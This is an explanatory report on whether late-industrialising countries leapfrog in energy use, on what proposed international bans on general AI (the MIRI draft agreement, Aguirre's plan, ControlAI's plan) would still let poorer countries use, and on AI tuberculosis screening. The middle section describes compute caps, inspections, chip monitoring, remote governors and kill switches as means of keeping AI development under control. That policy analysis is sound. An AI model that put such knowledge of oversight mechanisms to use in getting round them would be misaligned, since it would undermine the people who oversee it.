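A solar pump or an electric bus can save a lot of fuel without much changing how a country's energy use grows. In his case for leapfrogging, Goldemberg expected whole countries that industrialised late to need less energy than the pioneers had. Economists have since tested this on decades of data from dozens of countries. They find that efficient technology did spread, but the evidence that it reduced the energy needed for growth is weak.

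### What leapfrogging would predict

The tests use the income elasticity of energy demand, which Burke and Csereklyei (2016) define as the percentage change in energy use associated with a 1 per cent change in gross domestic product (GDP). The standard model for estimating it is:

*ln(energy per person) = constant + β × ln(income per person) + γ × ln(energy price) + error*

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm and β is the income elasticity. If income doubles and prices stay the same, energy use is multiplied by 2^β. With an elasticity of 0.7, that is about 1.62, so energy use per unit of output falls by 19 per cent (1.62 ÷ 2 = 0.81).

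A country whose energy use grows more slowly than its income (an elasticity below 1) becomes less energy-intensive as it grows. Rich countries did this too, so it is not in itself a leapfrog. Finding a leapfrog requires comparing developing countries with rich countries when they were equally poor. If better technology helped, developing countries should use less energy at the same income, or their energy use should rise more slowly as they grow, or both.

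People also take time to adjust, because they keep old cars and boilers for years. Many studies therefore add last year's energy use to the equation, as Liddle and Huntington (2020) explain in *Prices, Income and Energy Demand*, a review of the research. If the short-run elasticity is 0.2 and 70 per cent of last year's energy use carries over, the long-run elasticity is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 0.67. The figures below are long-run elasticities.

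### Van Benthem's test

In *Leapfrog or Backfire?*, an interview with the Breakthrough Institute, Arthur van Benthem describes working on long-term energy scenarios at Shell, where his team assumed that efficient technology would let China grow with less energy than rich countries had used. He had since become an economist at the Wharton School and tested the assumption.

Van Benthem's *Energy Leapfrogging* uses data on energy use, prices and GDP for 76 countries and eight sectors of the economy between 1960 and 2006. The elasticity tends to fall as countries get richer. In one version of his estimates, it drops from 0.90 below $3,500 per person to 0.33 above $30,000. Van Benthem therefore compared developing countries with today's rich countries in the years when each had an income of $3,500 to $10,000 per person, since comparing India with Germany in the same year, for example, would be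 misleading.

His simplest version gives an elasticity of 0.73 for developing countries and 0.63 for rich countries in the past. A doubling of income went with about 1.66 times the energy use in developing countries and 1.55 times in the rich ones. Leapfrogging would make the elasticity lower in developing countries, and here it is higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the true elasticities were equal, a gap at least this large would turn up about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.641).

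Another version allows for events that changed energy use everywhere in the same year, such as an oil crisis. The elasticities are 0.67 and 0.24, so a doubling of income went with 1.59 times the energy in developing countries and 1.18 times in the rich ones. This gap is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.066), and it is also the opposite of what leapfrogging predicts. Van Benthem tried three more ways of handling time, and the estimate for developing countries was higher in all of them.

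The first pair of estimates doesn't rule out a substantial leapfrog, because the margins of error are wide enough that the true elasticity in developing countries could have been roughly 0.3 lower than in the rich ones. The second pair almost rules one out. Van Benthem also found that developing countries used no less energy in total than rich countries had at the same income, though he puts less weight on this comparison because countries differ in climate, geography and much else.

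### Why efficient technology didn't save energy

Cars, refrigerators and lamps did become more efficient, so something must have offset the savings. Van Benthem's main explanation is that people at a given income now buy more goods that use energy. This is a broad version of the rebound effect, in which people use something more when efficiency makes it cheaper to run. He thinks the direct effect, such as driving further in a more economical car, is small. In his view, cheap energy services have a larger effect by encouraging companies to invent and sell new products that use energy, from air conditioners to advertising screens.

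Suppose a new car burns half as much fuel as an old one but is cheap enough that three times as many families can buy it. If each family drives as far as before, total fuel use rises by half. Van Benthem's example is the Maruti Alto, a small Indian car that cost about $3,500 and got 40 miles to the gallon. He contrasts it with the Ford Model T, which he calls a luxury for the American upper class in the 1920s. The Model T is an odd choice, since Ford was selling well over a million a year by then. Still, cars have become affordable at lower incomes.

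Van Benthem also considers outsourcing. When the United States was poor, it had few countries to which it could send its heavy industry. China now makes many heavy industrial goods for export, and the energy used to make them counts as China's. However, van Benthem's analysis of separate sectors suggests that outsourcing can't fully explain the lack of leapfrogging. His evidence on what people buy is also only suggestive, so the cause is less certain than the finding itself.

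If the rebound explanation is right, the lack of a leapfrog in these figures is disappointing for the climate but good for the people who got refrigerators and cars at incomes where earlier generations went without. Pakistani households that bought solar panels and then an air conditioner made a similar choice.

### Liddle and Huntington's changing answer

The energy economists Brantley Liddle and Hillard Huntington initially came to the opposite conclusion. Their working paper *Leap-Frogging and Energy Consumption* (Liddle and Huntington, 2019) covers 34 developing countries and 26 or 27 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1960 and 2016. It reports that developing economies were using less energy to grow than OECD members had at the same incomes. By a rough calculation, this had cut the growth of their energy use by about 35 per cent, for example from 4 per cent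 a year to 2.6 per cent.

Part of the disagreement with van Benthem may come from the data. The working paper covers ten more years in developing countries, a period when they had access to newer technology. It also has energy prices for rich countries from the 1960s and 1970s, while the country-level prices that van Benthem used began in 1978, according to Liddle and Huntington's review. Several of today's rich countries passed through the incomes being compared when oil was cheap, so without good price data from those years, it is hard to tell whether they used a lot of energy because their technology was poor or because fuel cost so little.

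Liddle and Huntington acknowledge that their result also depends on how they match countries at similar stages of development and on the rule they use for how technology spreads over time. The choice of countries can change the result too. They describe a 2002 study by Gately and Huntington that put the elasticity at about 1.0 for fast-growing developing countries, about 0.5 for slow-growing ones that imported oil, and well above 1 for oil exporters. A sample with many slow-growing oil importers would therefore make leapfrogging look more common than one with many oil exporters.

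The journal version has a more cautious title, *There's technology improvement, but is there economy-wide energy leapfrogging?* (Liddle and Huntington, 2021). Liddle and Huntington also expanded their dataset for an addendum, according to their data page (2020). The 35 per cent estimate comes from the working paper, so it is better treated as provisional.

Another paper by Liddle and Huntington, *Revisiting the Income Elasticity of Energy Consumption*, gives little support to the idea that growing economies now use less energy than rich ones did at the same income. They studied 37 OECD countries and 41 others, and most of their results put the income elasticity of energy use at around 0.7. They found no sign that it varied systematically with a country's level of development. The paper was not designed to compare countries that reached the same income decades apart, but if energy use responds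 to growth in much the same way everywhere, a large leapfrog would be surprising.

### Forty years on the same line

A simpler test is to plot energy use against income for many countries in one year, then see whether the line drops in later years. Csereklyei, Rubio Varas and Stern (2014) did this in *Energy and Economic Growth* for 99 countries at ten-year intervals from 1971 to 2010. They included firewood and other traditional fuels, because leaving these out makes poor countries seem to use far less energy than they do.

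The elasticity of energy use with respect to income stayed at around 0.7 throughout. The line relating the two fell slightly in the 1970s, by an amount that could be chance, and then stopped falling, which surprised the researchers. A country with a given income in 2010 therefore used about as much energy as one with that income in 1980. The world became less energy-intensive mainly because countries got richer and so moved along the line. In countries that did not grow, energy intensity tended to rise.

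Csereklyei and colleagues did not adjust for energy prices, so a price change could have hidden some improvement. Their result is still hard to reconcile with a large worldwide leapfrog over those four decades.

It may still be compatible with Goldemberg's older evidence that energy intensity peaked at lower levels in later industrialisers. Csereklyei and colleagues also looked at longer records for some European and American countries and found that energy intensity varied much more in the nineteenth century, even between countries with the same income. Countries have since become more alike. Later industrialisers could well have wasted less energy than the pioneers at first, and then had less waste left to avoid.

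### Using less energy and using cleaner energy

All these studies measure how much energy people use, whatever its source. A country could use as much energy as Spain did in 1960 and get all of it from dams and solar panels. It would have skipped the fossil fuel stage, but it would not count as a leapfrog in these studies.

The data also end in 2006, 2010 or 2016, too early to show what cheap solar can do. The world's solar panels produced ten times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2015. Seeing how much of the fossil stage countries are skipping now requires looking at where their electricity comes from.

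The table gives figures for 2025 from *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey by Ember, the clean-energy think tank.

| | Coal's share of electricity | All fossil fuels' share | Electricity use per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 71% | 73% | 1.4 MWh |
| China | 54% | 58% | 7.5 MWh |
| United States | 16% | 57% | 13.1 MWh |
| European Union | 9% | 29% | 6.2 MWh |
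| World | 33% | 57% | 3.9 MWh |

China now depends on fossil fuels for its electricity about as much as the United States does, though it burns mostly coal while the United States burns mostly gas, which is less polluting. China did not skip coal, and its coal plants generated 5,757 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 55 per cent of the world's coal power. But coal's share of China's electricity has fallen since 2015, when it was 70 per cent, and fossil generation fell by 0.9 per cent in 2025 even though electricity demand grew by 5 per cent.

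India's fossil generation fell by 3.3 per cent in the same year. This was the first year this century in which fossil generation fell in both countries, and the declines helped bring the world total down by 0.2 per cent. Mild weather accounts for part of India's 52 TWh drop, because it reduced demand by an estimated 32 TWh, mostly for cooling. If fossil plants had met that demand, the drop would have been about 20 TWh.

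*China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* (Chu, 2026) reports that coal provided 49.7 per cent of China's electricity in the first half of 2026, though this half-year figure isn't directly comparable with Ember's annual one. China Daily's *Integration of coal, new energy steers green push* (2026) reports that coal generation and coal's share of electricity were both still falling in the third quarter. But because coal power had rebounded earlier in the year, Liu (2026) questioned whether the decline would last in *Despite Record Renewable Growth, China Is Still Betting on Coal*.

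India's coal generation failed to grow over a two-year period for the first time in more than half a century, even though demand rose, according to *India’s coal power sees no growth over two years* (Choubey, 2026). But demand then picked up sharply. Sivalingam (2026) reports in *Quarterly energy snapshot for India* that total generation between July and September was 11 per cent higher than a year earlier, and that coal generation stayed high enough to run down coal stocks at power plants.

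Electricity is also only part of energy use, because factories burn coal directly to make steel and cement. The world is on course to use a record 8.94 billion tonnes of coal in 2026, partly because gas has become more expensive, according to *Global Coal Demand to Hit Record 8.94 Billion Tonnes in 2026* (Kizhakedath, 2026). Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025* reports that in the first month of the Iran war, at least eight countries announced plans to burn more coal or to review their plans to give it up, though Carbon Brief expects any return to coal to be limited.

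### India at China's income

India offers the best current evidence of a partial leapfrog. Its GDP per person, adjusted for local prices, passed $10,000 in 2025, a level China reached in about 2010. Fulghum and colleagues compare the two countries at that level and find that India generated 205 kilowatt-hours of wind and solar power per person, against 37 in China, and used less than half as much electricity per person overall. Solar power was nearly ten times as expensive when China was at this stage.

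They also report that India's electricity use per person rose by about 0.5 MWh as income per person doubled from $5,000 to $10,000, while China's rose by about 1.5 MWh. Use grew to roughly 1.6 times its starting level in India and roughly doubled in China, giving income elasticities of about 0.6 and 1.

This looks like the leapfrog that van Benthem could not find, but China is an unusual comparison. Csereklyei and colleagues' data for 2010 show that China used more energy than was normal for its income and India used less. India's economy also relies more on services and less on heavy industry than China's. If India builds more factories, as its government hopes, the difference could shrink.

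India has not skipped coal either. Its coal generation has grown by 46 per cent in ten years. Clean sources met only 48 per cent of the growth in demand between 2022 and 2025, though that was double their share in the previous decade. Fulghum and colleagues expect India's coal power to peak at less than a third of China's 2024 level. Their organisation wants this to happen, which is a reason for caution about the forecast, but India was building enough wind and solar farms to cover about two years of growth in demand. It will probably have a smaller and shorter coal stage than China did.

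### Poorer countries

Countries that have built less coal power can skip more of the fossil stage. Coal's share of Africa's electricity fell from 45 per cent in 2005 to 24 per cent in 2025, when renewables overtook it. Much of that coal power is in South Africa, which still gets 81 per cent of its electricity from coal. Egypt, Nigeria and Algeria also rely heavily on fossil fuels. Egypt gets more than twice as much sunlight as the Netherlands but generates only 4 per cent as much solar power per person.

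Some countries skipped fossil fuels in electricity. Nepal gets 99 per cent of its power from dams, Bhutan gets all of it that way, and Ethiopia is in a similar position. But these countries still need oil for most of their vehicles. Hydropower is also as old as coal power, and they could use it because they have suitable rivers, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a flat, dry country could do the same with solar panels.

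Between 2022 and 2025, the faster-growing economies of Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia still met most of their growth in electricity demand with fossil fuels. Brazil and Pakistan met all of theirs with low-carbon sources, though Pakistan's figure depends on uncertain estimates of its rooftop solar. But both countries already had large power systems to build on.

The Energy for Growth Hub argues that lower-income countries may partly leapfrog a grid built around large fossil-fuel plants, but are unlikely to go straight to one that runs entirely on wind, solar and storage while also connecting more people and growing their economies. It argues that they would need new power lines and power stations that can run on demand. Cheaper batteries have weakened this argument. The price of battery packs for storing electricity fell by 45 per cent in 2025 to $70 per kilowatt-hour, according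 to *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (Lempriere, 2026). But the batteries installed worldwide that year could shift only about 14 per cent of the new solar power to other times of day. A poor country that wants reliable electricity for its factories would still find it hard to do without dams, gas or another source that works at night.

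## What proposed bans on general AI would still permit

A poorer country can combine solar power with other sources of electricity. Under a ban on general AI, its freedom to combine different kinds of AI would depend on the ban's wording. Three proposals differ in what they would permit: a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence; Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*; and *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI. The first two would permit much more than narrow AI. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing general-purpose models, and Aguirre's proposal would let companies build bigger ones.

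### What countries could train under the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI draft. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades. It limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

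| Training compute | What happens above this level | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs permission, and inspectors monitor it | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of models that already exist | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training of new models | 2 years |

Under the agreement, countries would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

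The times in the table come from simple arithmetic. One H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision format that suits AI training. If it achieves half of that in practice, 16 chips manage:

*16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second*

Dividing 10^22 by this gives about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A small lab could reach the first limit in about a week on unmonitored chips but would need two years to reach the highest one. This is partly why Scher and colleagues chose that cluster size.

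A week on 16 chips is enough for a lot of useful work. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for every token (a word or part of a word) the model reads. A team adapting an existing model with 7 billion parameters could therefore train it on about 240 billion tokens before needing permission, which is probably far more text than anyone has collected in most African languages.

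The limit on new models is much tighter by today's standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because they expect that better methods will make models of any given size more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. Few poorer countries are likely to train models this large themselves, so they would mainly miss out on the better general-purpose models that American and Chinese companies would otherwise have built and sold to them.

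Universities could not avoid the rules by linking their chips, because the linked chips would count as one cluster. A university with 30 H100s might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud-computing customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any such data centre within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which could rule out some remote sites.

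### Running existing models

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. The agreement would let people keep using them. Many are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Scher and colleagues think stopping this would be infeasible. They also see good reasons to let data centres keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. A clinic or school in a poorer country could therefore keep using a chatbot over the internet or run a downloaded model on its own computer.

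Data centres would have to show inspectors that they were running models and not training new ones. One way is to slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors couldn't tell the difference, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The proposal would let people keep using existing models partly because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They write that if a model could largely automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train it. Models have become much more capable since then, so an agreement signed today might have to restrict the best of them, though older ones would probably stay available.

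### Exemptions for medicine and other specialised uses

Narrow AI has no automatic exemption from the training limits. A system for reading X-rays would need permission to train with more than 10^22 operations, just like a chatbot, unless the agreement's technical body granted an exemption. The draft lists medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests as candidates, along with anything else the body's director-general considers safe. An exempt project could expect approval below 10^24 operations and could exceed that level under supervision. Many narrow systems would use too little compute to need an exemption. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, according to Aguirre.

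The draft's rules on research are more lenient toward narrow AI. They permit and encourage work on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. They restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across separate sites, and on designing or making more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to monitor some of this restricted research and ban the rest. They could not fund or host banned research, or let their universities teach it.

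Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but argue that the compute limits would fail without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22 (10^24 ÷ 3^4). Sixteen H100s could then train it in nine days instead of two years. The argument is strong if one accepts the agreement's aim. But the same progress makes AI cheaper, which matters most to people with little money.

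### Permission from Washington and Beijing

For any training run above 10^22 operations, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes. If a hospital network in Ghana wanted to train a diagnostic model that large, approval from Ghana's government would not be enough.

The United States and China would also be the first members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions, including exemptions. According to MIRI's summary, the council might also arbitrate disputes. Other countries could join its debates only by invitation, though each would have a representative in the division that oversees research limits.

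Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic because the United States and China lead the world in AI, no agreement could work without them, and a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They expect that other powerful states might join the council later, depending on what each could negotiate. An agreement may well come about this way, but it would give poorer countries little protection. American and Chinese companies sell AI, so their governments would not obviously be neutral when judging a project that might compete with those companies.

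*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was another model available to MIRI's researchers. It gives every member country one vote in a conference that sets policy and the budget. The conference also elects ten of the council's 15 members from different regions, and the other five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Exemptions need a two-thirds majority of the council, or ten votes, so the ten elected members could grant one even if all five permanent members objected. A training request counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline.

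All members would share the cost under that version, whereas in the November 2025 draft only the council's members pay for the central budget. Poorer countries would save some money under the newer draft but lose their vote.

### Aguirre's higher ceiling

In the March 2025 text of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit and more than anyone had then used to train a model. A second cap limits a system's running speed to 10^20 operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s.

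Below these caps, the rules depend on three properties of a system. *Autonomy* means carrying out complex tasks with little supervision. *Generality* means handling many kinds of task, including ones the developers didn't train the system for. *Intelligence* means matching human experts at what the system does best. Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from combining all three.

Developers could train a system strong in only one property without permission, though national regulators might ask for a safety case (a documented argument that the risks are acceptably low) before anyone could use it. If the system were strong in two, its developers would have to register the training and pass independent audits before release. If it were strong in all three, they would need approval before training and would have to guarantee much more, including a kill switch that nobody can remove.

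Aguirre rates AlphaFold as strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so the narrow system and the general-purpose model would fall in the same tier. The newest models are harder to place because they match experts in many fields and can carry out long tasks by themselves. A regulator could reasonably decide that they are strong in intelligence, generality and autonomy. Poorer countries could then find these models harder to get than GPT-4, even if the models were well below the compute cap.

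Regulators in each country where people can use a model would decide whether to approve its safety case. This would give a poorer country more say than the MIRI draft does, but it would need people who can judge a complicated technical argument. Without them, it might have to accept decisions made elsewhere or wait longer for the model.

Aguirre's proposed rules for open-weight models could matter even more. He would not exempt these models from the safety rules, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. He also wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful ones. Someone with a poor internet connection might therefore be unable to download a model that richer people use online.

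Clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more would also need regular authorisation from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. The threshold is about 60 times higher than MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters, so it would spare many universities and small firms. But a national data centre above that size could stop working if a foreign company withheld authorisation.

Aguirre has since written a series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*. In a May 2026 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he argues for purpose-built tools under human control, with legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. The announcement of the series, which Donline (2026) reposted, promises compute rules that would leave beneficial AI development "wide open". It gives no new thresholds and doesn't mention poorer countries,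 though it calls for the benefits to be broadly shared.

### ControlAI's licences

ControlAI wants a more centralised system. *A Narrow Path* proposes laws and institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then international bodies to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Aguirre, who supports the plan, says it would send all frontier AI development through a single international body and use outright prohibitions instead of his graduated tiers. Poorer countries could presumably use what that body produced, but they could not build frontier models themselves.

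In a separate policy brief, ControlAI proposes national regulators that would license frontier developers and ban dangerous abilities, such as a system copying itself without authorisation. Licensing would apply to models above certain thresholds for compute and for scores on tests of general intelligence. If a model had to exceed both thresholds, a large medical system with a low general score would not need a licence. ControlAI aims to let countries keep the benefits of "practical AI", a phrase that could cover many general-purpose models as well as narrow ones.

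*A Narrow Path* describes a future in which humanity ends disease and extreme poverty while staying in control of AI. This hope is for the whole world, and the plan doesn't specify what a health ministry could buy during the 20 years. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025) identifies weaknesses in the plan's policies, including vague definitions, an inequitable licensing system, and too few incentives for states to sign. ControlAI's message has stayed broad. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who speaks for the group, calls on governments to act before another warning shot.

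### When is an AI system narrow?

Aguirre defines a narrow system as one that its developers specifically designed and trained for "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks." An X-ray reader easily fits this definition, but a self-driving car is a less clear case. Although driving is one task, Aguirre points out that doing it very reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world, such as knowing that a child could be running after a ball that rolls into the road.

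Language models make the problem harder. Suppose a health ministry takes an open-weight model, trains it further on national treatment guidelines and gives it to nurses as an assistant. The nurses use it for one job, but it is still a general-purpose model. A regulator could call it narrow because of its purpose or general because of its abilities.

The MIRI draft mostly avoids this question by counting operations. If the ministry's extra training stayed below 10^22 operations, the assistant's classification wouldn't matter. The definition would matter above that level, where the ministry might ask for a medical exemption, and in research, where officials would have to decide whether a project advanced general abilities. For example, the draft lists "scientific discovery" as a permitted application, but a system that could make discoveries in every field would be close to what the agreement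 is meant to prevent.

Under Aguirre's plan, the assistant might not count as narrow, but it could still avoid the strictest liability rules if it was weak, couldn't act without close human involvement or had used little enough compute. He would also regulate some narrow systems more strictly, such as an expert system for virology, because it could help someone make a dangerous virus.

The table compares these two proposals with a simpler rule that allows only narrow AI.

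| What a poorer country might want | MIRI draft | Aguirre | Narrow AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model that reads chest X-rays | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps with a safety case | Allowed |
| A nurses' assistant adapted from an existing open-weight model | Allowed, with permission if the extra training exceeds 10^22 FLOP | Allowed, with conditions that depend on its abilities | Doubtful |
| A subscription to an existing chatbot | Allowed | Allowed, with stricter conditions for more capable models | Not allowed |
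| A new language model that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train | Not allowed without an exemption | Allowed, with conditions that depend on its abilities | Not allowed |

A "narrow AI only" rule is therefore much stricter than Aguirre's plan. It is also stricter than the MIRI draft on models that people already use, but more permissive on very large narrow systems, which it would let anyone build without permission. A poorer country offered "specialised AI" in return for supporting a ban should find out whether the offer includes general-purpose models, since neither Aguirre's plan nor the MIRI draft requires it to give them up.

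### Joining or staying out

Access to chips is the main reason for a poorer country to join the MIRI agreement. Members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from each other, while non-members could normally expect a refusal. Even members would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy the machines that make AI chips.

Staying out could affect more than AI, because members would also need authorisation to sell non-members other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made with 28-nanometre or finer processes. Read literally, this covers the processors in most modern phones and laptops, though Scher and colleagues don't discuss what it would mean for finished devices. Non-members could still rent chips or use AI models over the internet, but they suggest that members could cut off this access too if necessary. Scher and colleagues also mention sanctions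 as a way to persuade reluctant states.

Members might still have trouble getting enough chips. The council could cap annual production, leaving room to replace old chips and allow "modest expansion" of approved uses. Countries with large data centres could keep replacing what they had, while those starting with almost nothing would depend on the expansion. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and the other members could act to ensure it didn't keep the means to develop superintelligence.

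Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble of their proposed AI agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear weapons while affirming that all members should benefit from peaceful nuclear technology. That treaty also commits members to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy if they are able to, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. MIRI's summary of the AI agreement's 15 articles includes no similar commitment. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one way to encourage countries to join, but they don't specify how much access, at what price or from whom.

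Aguirre's proposal also offers poorer countries little. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate the agreement first, and others could join later. Members could receive technical support to manage their AI systems, while export controls would limit non-members' access to advanced hardware. He also suggests that governments could tax AI companies and pay the proceeds to their citizens through public funds. He acknowledges that only some governments could do this, and mentions a more radical idea, a fund owned jointly by all humans. The earlier MIRI treaty came closest to promising help, since it let members make voluntary contributions towards training and beneficial uses of safe AI in other member countries. A poorer government that wanted a firmer commitment would have to negotiate it before signing.

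## Specialised AI in tuberculosis screening and monsoon forecasting

A rule that allowed only narrow AI would still permit software that reads chest X-rays or forecasts the weather. Poorer countries already use both, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly than most uses of AI in those countries. In each case, the software cheaply does one step that used to need an expert or a supercomputer, while people and other equipment still do the rest.

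### Why tuberculosis programmes went back to X-rays

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial disease, usually of the lungs, that drugs can cure. About 10.6 million people fell ill with it in 2025, nearly a quarter of them in India, according to Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026).

Rich countries used chest X-rays for mass screening during the twentieth century. In the 1990s, the World Health Organization (WHO) promoted a strategy against tuberculosis (TB) that relied mainly on examining sputum for the bacteria under a microscope. Microscopy was cheap, but it misses about half of people with the disease. Rao (2021) reports in *New TB Screening Tools Combine X-Rays & AI* that surveys in countries such as Vietnam, Kenya and Zambia helped change experts' minds. About 40 per cent of the people whose X-rays led to a TB diagnosis had no symptoms, so a clinic that waited for them to come in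 with a cough would have missed them.

X-ray machines have also become cheaper and small enough to carry in a backpack. Many rural areas have nobody trained to read the images, but the software can read them.

### How the software decides who needs a test

Screening with the software usually works like this:

1. A health worker takes a digital X-ray and sends it to the software. The founder of Qure.ai, an Indian company that makes one of these products, told Rao that the result comes back within a minute.
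2. The software gives the X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100, for how much it looks like TB. It also marks the suspicious areas on a second image, as Ministry of Health Malaysia's *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-ray* explains.
3. If the score is above a threshold that the TB programme has chosen, the patient gives a sputum sample for a rapid molecular test, which looks for the bacteria's DNA.
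4. Patients who test positive start treatment.

Lowering the threshold catches more people with TB but also sends more people without it for a laboratory test. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with TB whom the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without TB whom it clears. The WHO's minimum target for a test of this kind is 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity.

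Suppose a team screens 1,000 people in a badly affected area, and 10 of them have TB. Software that just meets the target flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 30 per cent of the 990 people without TB, or 297. The laboratory therefore tests 306 people instead of 1,000, and one in 34 of those 306 has TB.

Researchers often compare products by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with TB gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 gives almost exactly the WHO's minimum figures. With an AUC of 0.8, a programme that caught 90 per cent of cases would have a specificity of about 46 per cent. The table compares the two AUCs for the same 1,000 people, assuming that each laboratory test costs $8.

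| | AUC of 0.9 | AUC of 0.8 | Test everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with TB sent for a test | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| People without TB sent for a test | 297 | 535 | 990 |
| Total laboratory tests | 306 | 544 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the tests | $2,448 | $4,352 | $8,000 |

The better product saves $5,552 on tests, or about $5.55 for each person screened. Screening would therefore be cheaper than testing everyone only if the X-ray, software and staff time together cost less than that per person. With the weaker product, the limit would be about $3.65.

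Few programmes could afford to test everyone, so a more realistic comparison is with a human reader. Andrew Codlin, who works on TB screening in Vietnam, told Rao that a human reader might flag 100 X-rays to find 10 people with TB, while Qure.ai's software would flag 50 to find the same number. This is a rough illustration from someone who uses the technology, but it shows that most of the saving comes from flagging fewer people who don't have TB.

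### How accurate it is

In 2021, *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* compared 12 products with two doctors who read the same X-rays. Six performed as well as the more experienced doctor. But most products did worse on people who had had TB before, and the type of X-ray machine affected how some performed.

Three years later, *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* tested 12 products on 774 people in South Africa, a third of whom had TB. Two products had an AUC of about 0.9, five were between 0.8 and 0.9, and three were below 0.8. The right threshold differed between products and between versions of the same product. A clinic that installs an update without rechecking the threshold could start missing patients or overwhelm its laboratory.

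Some of the "false alarms" in these studies may be real cases that the laboratory missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone who had drug-resistant TB. Of those whom the software flagged but whose routine sputum test was negative, more than 30 per cent were later found to have TB. Some fell ill during the follow-up, which typically lasted 4.6 years, while others had TB from the start. Routine testing had found only 7 of the 23 people who already had the disease. These people were at unusually high risk, so the share would be lower in an ordinary village. Still, more accurate X-ray software would have done little for patients whose TB the next test missed.

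### What the WHO recommends and who uses it

In 2021, the WHO conditionally recommended that TB programmes could use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. It rated the evidence as low-certainty and had assessed only three products. Many more have come onto the market since.

After an independent evaluation, the WHO approved six software products for detecting TB in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The WHO still doesn't recommend the software for children under 15, and anyone the software flags needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

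By March 2026, more than 22 countries were using AI to screen for TB with support from the Global Fund, a large international funder of health programmes, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world’s deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026). The worldwide total is probably higher, because this figure covers only one funder and Rao reported that Qure.ai's product alone was in 20 countries in 2021.

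There is less evidence on how many extra patients the software finds in practice. In the Indian city of Nagpur, the health organisation PATH and a local non-profit offered free X-rays to private patients who might have TB and used Qure.ai's software to read them. A PATH manager told Rao that this found 13 per cent more cases. The increase can't all be attributed to the software, because the X-rays were free and the project also arranged laboratory tests. The fast results probably helped too, because patients who don't feel better often switch doctors before they are diagnosed.

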